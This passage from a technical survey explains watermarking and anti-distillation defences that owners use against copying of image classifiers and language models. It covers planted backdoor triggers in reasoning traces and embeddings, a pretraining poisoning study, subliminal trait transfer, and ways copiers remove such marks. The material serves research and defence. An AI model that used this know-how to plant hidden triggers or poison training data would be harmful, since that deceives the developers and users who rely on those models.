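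1. The owner makes trigger pictures by combining two ordinary classes, as in MEA-Defender, and stores the victim's features for them.
2. For each query, the system calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1 from the distance between the query's features and the stored ones.
3. If the victim's highest probability is at least 0.95, the system replaces s with s², which reduces the distortion for customers whose pictures resemble the training data.
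4. The system mixes the true logits with those of a real picture from the target class, using the formula (1 − s^α) · l_true + s^α · l_target.
5. With probability s^β, it discards this answer and returns the target class.

The owner chooses α and β, both greater than 1. In the earlier example, if α = 2, β = 4 and the saloon's similarity s is 0.5, the target logits have a share of 0.5² = 0.25. If a typical frog has logits of 0, 1 and 5, the mixed logits are 3, 1.75 and 1.25, and the probabilities become 0.685, 0.196 and 0.119. The mixed answer is still "car", but one query in 16 (0.5⁴) with this similarity returns "frog". For a picture on which the victim is at least 95% confident, the similarity falls to 0.25 and the chance of a false answer to one in 256.

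The random false answers are meant for thieves who keep only the top class, or hard label. Xu and colleagues calculate that, in an example with ten classes, a hard label can carry roughly 3.3 bits and the class takes up all of them, so they spread the information about similarity over many answers. The calculation doesn't show that earlier methods must fail, because other watermarks also use many answers, and HoneypotNet's results with Black-Box Dissector show that hard labels can carry a backdoor without random replacement.

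Under Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, Neural Honeytrace's mark worked on 65.0% of triggers with soft labels and 47.8% with hard labels. It was more resistant than older watermarks to the thief's attempts to clean the answers. For example, when the thief sent three altered versions of each picture and averaged the results, MEA-Defender's success rate fell from 61.8% to 15.6%, while Neural Honeytrace's was 68.8%. The mark also worked on an average of 61.4% of triggers after three older data-free attacks. Pruning didn't reduce its success rate, even when the pruning made the copy much less accurate.

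Xu and colleagues say that, in the worst case, an owner would need 1,857 queries to prove ownership with Neural Honeytrace and 193,252 with MEA-Defender. They calculate these numbers from the lowest success rates, 20.4% and 2.0%, with the formula

N = 2(Z_{α/2} + Z_β)² / d²

Here α and β are the acceptable rates of false accusations and missed copies, set at 0.01% and 1%, and the Z values are the corresponding points on a bell curve. The d should be a difference measured in standard deviations, but the paper uses the raw success rate, which probably makes both totals much too high. At 20.4%, 100 triggers would produce about 20 planted answers, which is strong evidence if independent models give only one or two. Neural Honeytrace still has the advantage, but the exact totals are unreliable.

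The service was about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10 test pictures, but its answers to less familiar pictures seem to have worsened more. Copies of the bird classifier made with Knockoff Nets were 42.6% accurate, compared with about 74% under the four other watermarks tested. An owner may welcome a worse copy, but honest customers with unusual pictures receive the same distorted answers. The rule in the third step can't reliably distinguish these customers from thieves, a problem Mei and colleagues raise about defences of this type. When the thief used CIFAR-10's own training pictures, the rule also protected the thief from distorted answers, so the copy's accuracy rose to 89.4% and the mark's success rate fell to 29.2%.

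Using a different architecture from the victim's made the copy much less accurate in Xu and colleagues' results, though they describe the drop as slight. A VGG16 copy of a VGG16 victim was 83.2% accurate, while a ResNet18 copy was 54.0% accurate. Such a poor copy may be of little use to a thief, whether or not it contains a mark.

They also tested a thief who knew the defence fully and had examples of the victim's answers before and after the distortion. The thief trained a network to recover the true answers, then trained a copy on them. This cut the mark's success rate from 65.0% to 11.8%, but also cut the copy's accuracy from 83.2% to 64.2%. Against the older watermarks, the same method removed most of the mark and left copies about 85% to 86% accurate. An outsider would rarely have the unaltered answers, and the owner can change the trigger at any time. HoneypotNet has not been put through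 a comparable test.

Xu and colleagues didn't include HoneypotNet in their comparison, but both teams used Knockoff Nets on the same four tasks. For HoneypotNet, the table leaves out triggered pictures from the target class:

| Victim's task | HoneypotNet: copy's accuracy | HoneypotNet: success | Neural Honeytrace: copy's accuracy | Neural Honeytrace: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 65.0% |
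| CIFAR-100 | 50.6% | 85.6% | 47.0% | 52.4% |
| Birds | 60.0% | 78.4% | 42.6% | 52.8% |
| Objects | 69.0% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 59.6% |

HoneypotNet has a higher success rate than Neural Honeytrace on three of the four tasks, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the teams used different victim networks and, for the two CIFAR tasks, different query photographs. An owner can paste HoneypotNet's patch onto any picture to try to make the copy fail, while Neural Honeytrace's default triggers are complete pictures, suited mainly to recognising a copy. HoneypotNet's success rates come from its designers' own tests, and no independent team appears to have published a replication or an attack designed against it.

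## Marks and triggers in copied language models

The owner of a language model controls more of a copier's training data than the owner of an image classifier does, because the model generates both the tokens the copy learns to predict and much of the text it predicts them from. The owner can use this control to bias the model's word choice slightly in every answer, or to plant one strange association that a particular phrase triggers.

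### Favoured tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023 as a way to recognise machine-written text. Before the model chooses a token, a program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens. The list usually changes from one position to the next, so no single word becomes noticeably more common.

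Suppose the teacher is explaining why 91 isn't prime and has just written "we can". In this invented example, four tokens could come next and δ is 1:

| Next token | Green? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| divide | no | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| split | yes | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| write | no | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| factor | yes | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The green tokens' combined share rises from 40% to 64%. A student model trained on many such answers learns some of this preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls the text "radioactive" because it leaves traces in models trained on it.

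The owner detects these traces by counting green tokens. Suppose the green list always covers half the vocabulary and the student picks a green token 52% of the time. In 100 tokens, the student produces about 52 green ones, while an unrelated model produces about 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so the difference could easily be chance. In 10,000 tokens, the student produces about 5,200, while an unrelated model produces about 5,000 with a standard deviation of only 50. The probability that an unrelated model would produce at least 5,200, called the p-value, is about 1 in 30,000.

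Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned a Llama 1 model, the student, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. An owner who can download the student's weights can feed marked text through it and read the next-token probabilities, which recreates the contexts in which the student learned the preference. With this access, the test gave a p-value below one in 100,000 when 5% of the training text was marked. With access only to the student's API, the owner needed about 10% marked text and roughly 10,000 queries. Both percentages are for an owner who doesn't know which answers the copier used. For an owner who had kept the answers sent to the copier, 1% was enough.

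Repetition can cause false positives in the owner's test. A student shown marked text in its prompt may repeat parts of it, including green tokens. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude these repeats, their test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student that had never trained on marked text. When they excluded the repeats, the p-values were consistent with chance.

The student also inherits the mark well only if few preceding tokens determine the green list. In a test on 30,000 tokens from a student trained entirely on marked text, the p-value was around 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 10⁻¹·⁴ with four. The student sees each longer combination of tokens too rarely to learn which tokens the teacher favours after it.

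### Choosing tokens the student will learn from

The ordinary watermark gives every green token the same push, whether or not the student is likely to learn from it. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt a technique from Antidistillation Sampling, which was designed to make students worse, and use it to mark them. A small open model, the proxy, stands in for the unknown student. The push on token t is proportional to

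Δ_t = q_t · (1[t is green] − L)

where q_t is the proxy's probability for the token, the bracketed indicator is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If the proxy's probabilities match the "before" column above, L is 0.40. The pushes are then −0.16 for "divide", +0.18 for "split", −0.08 for "write" and +0.06 for "factor".

The formula approximates how much a training step on each token would raise the student's preference for green tokens. "Split" gets three times the push of "factor" because the proxy assigns it three times the probability. When the proxy assigns almost all the probability to one token, all the pushes are close to zero, which helps protect steps such as the result of a sum.

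Xu, Robey and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, with 100 marked and 100 unmarked students for each method. In the hardest test, the owner had only API access and the student's architecture differed from the proxy's. At a threshold that no unmarked student crossed, the new method detected 55% of marked students and the ordinary watermark 24%. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

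At the mark strength used in this test, the teacher solved about two-thirds of its problems under either method. Stronger marks lowered its accuracy further and produced more mistakes and repetition. A provider is unlikely to accept this for every customer, so the paper suggests marking only the answers to suspicious requests. A copier who spreads requests over many accounts would then collect a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the mark becomes harder to detect as the marked share falls.

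### A trigger inside the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, plant a trigger in the student instead. They published the method in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. The teacher solves the customer's problem and writes a reasoning trace as usual.
2. For one trace in ten, a second language model rewrites the text. Its instructions are to keep the logical steps and final answer, and to hide a statement such as "x137 = 666" somewhere in the trace.
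3. The customer receives the rewritten trace.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner prompts it with "x137 =" and checks whether it answers "666".

The teacher includes the trigger "x137 =" in its own answer, so the copier's queries don't need to contain it. The student then learns to continue the trigger with "666".

The teacher was a model with 7 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues trained three students on its marked answers to school mathematics problems and repeated each ownership test 100 times:

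| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 | False alarms with 5 | False alarms with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes the false-alarm rate as essentially zero, which is fair for most of these results, but the 2% would matter in an accusation of theft. The trials also used repeated prompts on the same few models, so they don't show how often other developers' models would answer "666". That number is so famous that an unrelated model could produce it by chance, so an arbitrary number would be a better choice for an owner.

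Sentences work as triggers too. In one version, the planted text pairs the question "Who is your teacher?" with the answer "Canada Goose". Five queries were again enough to recognise the students reliably. Another version plants a statement that the student learned from watermarked outputs, but it was less reliable in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

In the same comparison, the ordinary green-list watermark went undetected in both Llama students, even with 20 queries. This was a hard test for it, because 20 answers contain at most about 20,000 tokens, and Sander and colleagues counted 600,000 when they had only API access. The results still show that a trigger takes far fewer queries to check.

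A provider that hides its model's reasoning, as several now do, would have to plant the statement in the final answer or in the summary of the reasoning that customers see. Ma and colleagues didn't test either option, and a stray "x137 = 666" would be easier to notice in a short answer.

### Rewriting traces to weaken the student

Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to make traces less useful for training. They had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter. For each instruction, they trained small stand-in student models on 100 rewritten traces, and they kept the instruction that reduced the students' accuracy most. After five rounds, the best instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

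Training on these rewritten traces reduced the Qwen student's score on school mathematics from 74.9% to 13.6%, and the smaller Llama student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. The Qwen student scored 6.1% when it trained only on final answers. Rewriting the reasoning therefore protected it almost as well as deleting it, and customers still received an explanation.

The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter had 120 billion parameters, far more than the teacher, and a company protecting its best model has no better one to do the rewriting. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the teacher's accuracy fell slightly to 88.1% and the Llama student still reached 30.2%. When the 120-billion-parameter model was both teacher and rewriter, the student reached 19.9%, compared with 54.5% on the original traces. Rewriting can therefore work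 without a stronger model, though less well than in the headline result. All these tests trained the students by fine-tuning alone, an approach that Javaheri and colleagues criticise.

Customers may also dislike the prose. A language model rated the rewritten traces 3.8 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.0 for the originals, but the researchers didn't ask people to rate them. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes smaller changes and plants no mark. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and puts each conclusion before the steps that led to it. In a small survey, most people found the result about as informative as the original. A 32-billion-parameter student model scored 46.9% on a mathematics competition after training on these traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the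 originals.

### Marks in embeddings

Some APIs return embeddings instead of text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Customers use embeddings to search or classify documents, and an attacker can train a model to return the same lists.

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced a backdoor for such services called EmbMarker. The owner secretly picks 20 fairly common words as triggers and one embedding, e_target, as the mark. If a passage contains c different trigger words, the service returns

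e = [(1 − Q) · e_original + Q · e_target] / ‖(1 − Q) · e_original + Q · e_target‖

with Q = min(c, 4)/4. The division keeps the list at length one. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the original is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1). One trigger word changes the answer to (0.95, 0.32), and four change it to (0, 1). Few ordinary passages contain several trigger words, so most customers receive an embedding close to the original.

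To test a suspect service, the owner sends some passages made of four trigger words and others with none, then compares how close the returned embeddings are to the target embedding. Peng and colleagues copied OpenAI's embeddings using four text datasets. The triggers raised the average cosine similarity to the target by 0.04 to 0.13. These shifts were small, but every p-value was below 0.00001. Classifiers built on the marked embeddings lost at most about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The copies responded to four triggers together even when no passage in their training data contained four, so they had learned to add up the effects of single words.

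EmbMarker's common target is also its weakness. A copier can compare the service's embeddings with those of a standard model and look for pairs of passages whose distance differs greatly between the two. Those passages probably contain triggers, and the copier can then remove the direction their embeddings share, as *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Shetty and colleagues devised this attack in *WARDEN* (2024) and say it makes any existing system using EmbMarker vulnerable. Their replacement uses several targets instead of one.

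*Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) describes an attack that exploits these marks' dependence on particular words, regardless of what the passage means. Chen, Liang and colleagues present a newer design in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026).

### How much planted text is enough

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary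 text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

The figure of 250 documents may well not carry over to API outputs. If it did, an owner who marked one answer in ten would need the copier to train on only 2,500 answers. But the attackers who planted the documents controlled every word, whereas an API owner has to fit the mark into a useful answer to a user's question. The planted response was also gibberish, which is easy to learn and measure. Copiers choose which answers to keep and may train further on their own data. They may also change only a small part of the student's weights. When Sander and colleagues tested one method that does this, the p-value for the green-list mark was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻³² after full fine-tuning.

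Other differences favour the owner. A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with pretraining data, and copiers often go through it several times. In the 2025 study's fine-tuning experiments, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the study's trigger was in the prompts, where an API owner can't put one.

Ma and colleagues' data are closer to the real situation. They trained on about 5,200 mathematics problems and planted a statement in one trace in ten, so each student saw roughly 520 planted statements, four times each. This was enough, but they didn't report results for smaller shares, so the minimum is unknown. A copier who needs only 1,000 traces, as in the s1 experiment, would receive about 100 planted statements at the same rate.

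Green-list marks need more text than the 250 planted documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, the student model trained on about 14 million tokens, and an owner with API access needed 10% of them, or about 1.4 million, to be marked.

### Signals in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious way to pass on a behaviour, which they call subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and deleted every sequence that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

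A short calculation explains why this is possible. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix showing how the outputs respond to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

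Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects too.

An owner could give the teacher a harmless quirk and later look for it in a suspect model. The copier couldn't filter out the quirk by reading the teacher's answers, because the answers needn't mention it. However, the calculation behind subliminal learning fails when the two models start from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer between different base models. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers starts from different weights, so its model probably wouldn't pick up the quirk. The method is more promising for an owner who has released a model's weights and suspects someone of fine-tuning that model on answers from a newer version.

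### Paraphrasing, filtering and mixing teachers

A copier who suspects a mark can rewrite the answers before training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested this on green lists and on SynthID-Text, a watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. They also tried to estimate which tokens the watermark boosts in the teacher's answers by finding those that became more likely in the student's predictions after training, given the same preceding words. A copier can then avoid those tokens when paraphrasing the answers, or train on the original answers and make the tokens less likely when the trained student generates text.

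The table gives the median p-values for a Llama student with 7 billion parameters:

| Watermark and tokens examined | No countermeasure | Ordinary paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Correction in the finished student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one preceding token; 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two preceding tokens; 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
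| SynthID-Text, one preceding token; 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Ordinary paraphrasing removed the weaker green-list mark but left the stronger one easy to detect. Targeted paraphrasing removed both. Correcting the finished student is the most attractive option for a copier, since Pan and colleagues found it preserved the student's abilities better than paraphrasing. They say it eliminates the mark thoroughly, but in the first row the p-value fell from 0.099 to 0.012 as the tokens examined rose from 10,000 to 30,000. An owner who examined a million tokens might still find the mark.

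Further training on human-written text also weakens a green-list mark. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, it raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence of the mark.

Planted statements survive paraphrasing better, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning is likely to keep "x137 = 666". Paraphrasing even made Ma and colleagues' mark easier to detect. When they deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, the mark remained detectable and the student model became much worse at mathematics.

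A copier could filter more precisely with a program that lists unusual phrases repeated across unrelated answers. The same odd statement appears in one trace in ten, in problems that have nothing to do with it, so the program should find it quickly. Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier didn't know the planted text, and they didn't test such a search. The American agencies say that the Chinese companies check incoming answers for countermeasures, so an owner should expect such a search. The owner could use many different statements, but then the student would see each one less often.

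Copiers can also mix output from several teachers, and the agencies list more than one American model as a source for some of the companies they accuse. Mixing reduces each teacher's share of the training data, which weakens a green-list mark. Pan and colleagues add that marks from different teachers can interfere with each other. Sander and colleagues' results suggest that an owner with API access could still detect a teacher that supplied a tenth of the text. But that study, like the one by Xu, Robey and colleagues, diluted the marked text with unmarked text from the same teacher.

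Mixing should weaken a planted statement less, because other teachers' answers are unlikely to mention "x137" and so should not cause the student to unlearn it. This would fit the finding that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. But Ma and colleagues assumed a single teacher throughout, so whether a trigger survives in a student with several teachers remains untested.

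## Answers designed to make a copied language model worse

A hidden mark lets an owner recognise a copied language model, but the copy still works about as well as it would without the mark. Anti-distillation tries to make the copy less capable while customers still get correct answers. Trace rewriting, described in the previous section, is one way to do this. Other methods change how the original model chooses its tokens, delete sentences from its output, or leave each answer unchanged but reduce the variety of what a copier can collect.

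### Steering the teacher towards harmful tokens

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that most later work builds on or criticises. The method changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. A proxy stands in for the unknown student, as in Antidistillation Fingerprinting, which adapts this method. A loss ℓ measures how badly the proxy does on a chosen task, such as school mathematics.

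Suppose a student trains on one token that the teacher might write next. A training step of size η would move the proxy's weights from θ to

θ + η · ∇log p(token; θ)

where p is the proxy's probability for the token, given the text so far. If ℓ is higher after this step, the token harms the student. Testing every token in the vocabulary this way would take tens of thousands of training steps for each word of the answer, so Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. For a small step, the change in ℓ is η times the dot product

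∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(token; θ)

The same dot product also shows how the token's log-probability would change if the proxy's weights moved in the direction that raises ℓ. The owner can therefore make a second copy of the proxy, shift its weights slightly in that direction so that it becomes a little worse at mathematics, and compare the two:

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number. Tokens that the worse proxy favours are the ones likely to make a student worse. One run of each proxy gives Δ for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

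exp[log p_T(token)/τ + λ · Δ(token)]

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher has found that 5 doesn't divide 91 and is about to start a new sentence. In this invented example, τ is 1 and only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | λ · Δ | With the defence | With λ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
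| Next | 0.600 | −0.5 | 0.389 | 0.175 |
| Then | 0.300 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.238 |
| Perhaps | 0.100 | +1.0 | 0.290 | 0.587 |

A larger λ harms the student more, but it also makes the teacher produce text it would otherwise rarely write, and the teacher's later reasoning has to build on that text.

Savani and colleagues tested Antidistillation Sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the proxy and the student had different designs. They compared it with raising the teacher's sampling temperature, which also produces worse training data. Antidistillation Sampling left the student less accurate than before distillation while the teacher was still 70% accurate, whereas raising the temperature did so only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

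The example traces in the paper make that result look less attractive. When the teacher was about 82% accurate, its trace was readable apart from a few slips. At about 71%, a trace about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated over and over, followed by an apology for being unable to help with sales calculations. At 28%, the trace was mostly fragments in several languages, though it ended with the right answer, as did the other two.

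Accuracy can stay high despite such text partly because of how researchers measure it. Using a procedure from Savani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues add a request for the final answer to the finished trace and score what the model writes next. A customer who wants to follow the reasoning would judge the same output differently.

### Retraining the teacher's last layer

Antidistillation Sampling has to run the proxies for every token it generates. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe* (short for "defensive output generation"), do the work in advance by fine-tuning the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal features into token scores. The training loss is, in simplified form,

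L = L_task − λ · KL(P_teacher ‖ P_proxy)

L_task keeps the teacher accurate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the teacher's token probabilities are from those of a small proxy model. The minus sign makes training increase this distance. (The paper prints a plus sign, but according to its text, training should maximise the divergence.) The KL term applies only to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't push the teacher's probabilities for the final answer away from the proxy's.

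The teacher thus learns to reason in ways that a small model wouldn't predict. In a trace that Li and colleagues consider successful, it expresses more doubt and repeats unnecessary checks. In another, which they call a rare failure, it mixes languages and writes meaningless reasoning before giving the correct answer.

They trained the last layer for only 100 steps on school mathematics problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter teacher and two students with about 1 billion parameters each:

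| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| School science | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| Common sense | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The harm spread to subjects that weren't in the defensive training, which is important because an owner can't prepare for every skill a copier might want. But the defence is sensitive to its strength setting, λ. A third of the default value gave only modest protection, while about three times the default reduced the teacher's accuracy to near zero along with the student's.

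Li and colleagues add that the protection would remain if the owner released the model's weights. This is doubtful, because anyone with the weights can retrain the last layer.

### Traces that a copier can spot

A copier who notices altered traces can throw them away or ask again. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) found that the average trace from Antidistillation Sampling contained about 600 repeated tokens, and that about 59% of the text had no meaningful content. A very simple program could find such traces.

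Their own method, TARS (Thought Anchor RemovalS), deletes a few sentences from a finished trace. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning:

1. The owner looks at the teacher's attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier words it draws on, and picks those that keep returning to a few earlier sentences.
2. The owner scores each sentence by how strongly these heads draw on it later in the trace.
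3. A classifier sorts the sentences by purpose, such as planning, checking or calculating.
4. The owner deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then checks. Within each group, the highest scores go first. The statement of the problem and the final answer stay.

In the trace about 91, the defence would remove "Let me try the small primes in order" and probably keep "91 ÷ 7 = 13". The reader can still follow the calculation, but the student model would not be trained on the text showing how the teacher model chose what to try.

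The students became less accurate as the owner deleted more sentences. The deletions happen after the teacher has answered, so they can't lower its measured accuracy, but they do lower the quality of the trace, as these results on competition mathematics show. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the table gives it relative to unaltered traces. Another language model rated the quality of the traces.

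| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Relative perplexity | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, weakest | 53.8% | 1.02 | 4.44 |
| Antidistillation Sampling, strongest | 40.2% | 1.02 | 2.97 |
| TARS, up to 5 deletions | 54.7% | 1.24 | 4.34 |
| TARS, up to 30 deletions | 54.7% | 2.75 | 2.56 |

TARS does worse than Antidistillation Sampling on perplexity, which a copier can easily measure. Hartman and colleagues give more weight to two measures that compare the wording and meaning of each trace with the original. TARS does much better on these in most settings, but a copier can't make that comparison without seeing the original. On school mathematics, removing up to 15 sentences lowered the quality rating from 4.89 to 1.73, so the method is hard to notice only when it removes few sentences.

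The tests also included copiers who adapt to the defence. Against TARS, the copier asked each question four times and kept the longest answer, hoping to get a trace with fewer deletions. This didn't help and sometimes made the student worse, probably because TARS had shortened all four answers. Against Antidistillation Sampling, the copier also filtered out repetitive traces, and the student clearly improved.

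A better attack on TARS would use another model to fill in the missing steps. Javaheri and colleagues similarly had a 3-billion-parameter model expand the short summaries that commercial APIs return, then used reinforcement learning, and matched the gains from full hidden traces. A TARS trace may be easier to complete than a summary because it keeps the calculations.

### Correct answers with unreadable reasoning

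Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, call the combination of a right answer and incoherent reasoning "anti-distillation hacking". They argue that a defence should be judged on readable reasoning as well as accuracy. Their method, CALA, leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and trains a small additional network, the adapter A, which corrects the token scores:

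z = z_teacher + δ · A(h)

Here h is the teacher's last set of internal features, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner can change at any time without retraining.

During training, an update step makes a proxy student worse at predicting the teacher's text. The adapter then moves the teacher's probabilities towards those of the weakened proxy, most strongly where the proxy's next-token predictions are uncertain. It uses only the proxy's most likely tokens, which should keep out the strange fragments. Two further terms keep the output close to the teacher's normal predictions and to those of one of its middle layers, which helps the text stay fluent.

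The aims of harming the student and preserving the text often pull the adapter in opposite directions. If g_u is the gradient for preserving the text and g_a the gradient for harming the student, each training step uses g_u + λ · g_a, with

λ = max(0, κ − (g_u · g_a) / ‖g_a‖²)

The fraction measures how far the first gradient already serves the second aim, and κ is the minimum the owner wants. When κ is 0.5, a fraction of 0.3 gives a λ of 0.2, and a fraction of −0.3, which means the two aims conflict, raises λ to 0.8.

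CALA slows generation much less than Antidistillation Sampling does. On one graphics processor, a batch of 64 answers took 25.8 seconds without a defence, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with Antidistillation Sampling. Judging by the reported speeds, Antidistillation Sampling also produced almost twice as much text, so only part of its delay came from running the proxies.

The following results are for a 3-billion-parameter student on school mathematics. In the filtered tests, the copier discarded the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity before training. "ADS" stands for Antidistillation Sampling.

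| Teacher's accuracy | Student, CALA | Student, ADS | Student, CALA filtered | Student, ADS filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| about 84% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| about 79% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| about 65% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

Before the copier filters, CALA protects better at every setting. After filtering, it keeps an advantage only at the two milder settings, the only ones a provider would likely consider. At the strongest setting, filtering raises the student's score by more than ten points.

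A language model rated CALA's text as more fluent than Antidistillation Sampling's. Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning, so Dao and colleagues also had 50 traces from each method audited without revealing which method had produced them. The reasoning was strictly valid in 36 CALA traces and 31 Antidistillation Sampling traces, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 14 CALA traces would mislead a customer who checked the steps.

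Comparisons with Antidistillation Sampling also depend on how strongly the team making the comparison applied it. The weakest setting Hartman and colleagues used on school mathematics cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. Dao and colleagues found a setting that left the same teacher at 89.7%, so an owner would not have to accept as much damage as Hartman and colleagues report on that test.

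### Sharing randomness between accounts

All these methods give worse reasoning to anyone who receives the altered answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, or LADS, tries to avoid this by changing how answers to different accounts relate to one another. A language model normally makes a fresh random draw for each token, so two people who ask the same question usually get different wording. Under LADS, the provider chooses the random numbers as follows:

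1. It sorts each prompt into a group of prompts with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many prompts in that group the account has sent.
3. It uses the group and the count to set the seed, the number that determines all the random draws for that answer.

If one customer asks twice whether 91 is prime, the two requests use different seeds, so the answers are as independent as before. But if a copier asks once from each of 100 accounts, all 100 requests use the same seed and produce the same answer. A slightly reworded question should still produce a very similar answer.

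In the simplest case, which ignores the prompts, a copier with K accounts and T queries per account would normally have KT independent examples. The gap between the student's training error and its true error would then shrink in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared randomness, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so with 100 accounts the gap is ten times as large as it would be with independent examples. When prompts differ, the paper's bound replaces K with N, the number of groups the copier's prompts fall into. Under this bound, the loss is therefore large only if the copier has many more accounts than groups.

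The language-model test used a teacher with 397 billion parameters, which answered ten wordings of each question. To allow for sorting errors, prompts in the same group shared a seed only 70% of the time. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
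| Competition mathematics, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their improvement, so LADS slows copying but doesn't prevent it. The test also favours LADS, which targets repeated questions, because every question was asked ten times. A copier with ten times as many different questions would lose less of the improvement.

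The paper acknowledges that a copier could send all similar prompts from one account or reword them so they fall into different groups. Concentrating prompts in one account makes that account easier to notice, but the reported campaigns suggest this doesn't always stop a copier. In the larger campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each. Even with perfect sharing between accounts, one account of that size would have supplied far more independent answers than the 1,000 traces used in the s1 experiment.

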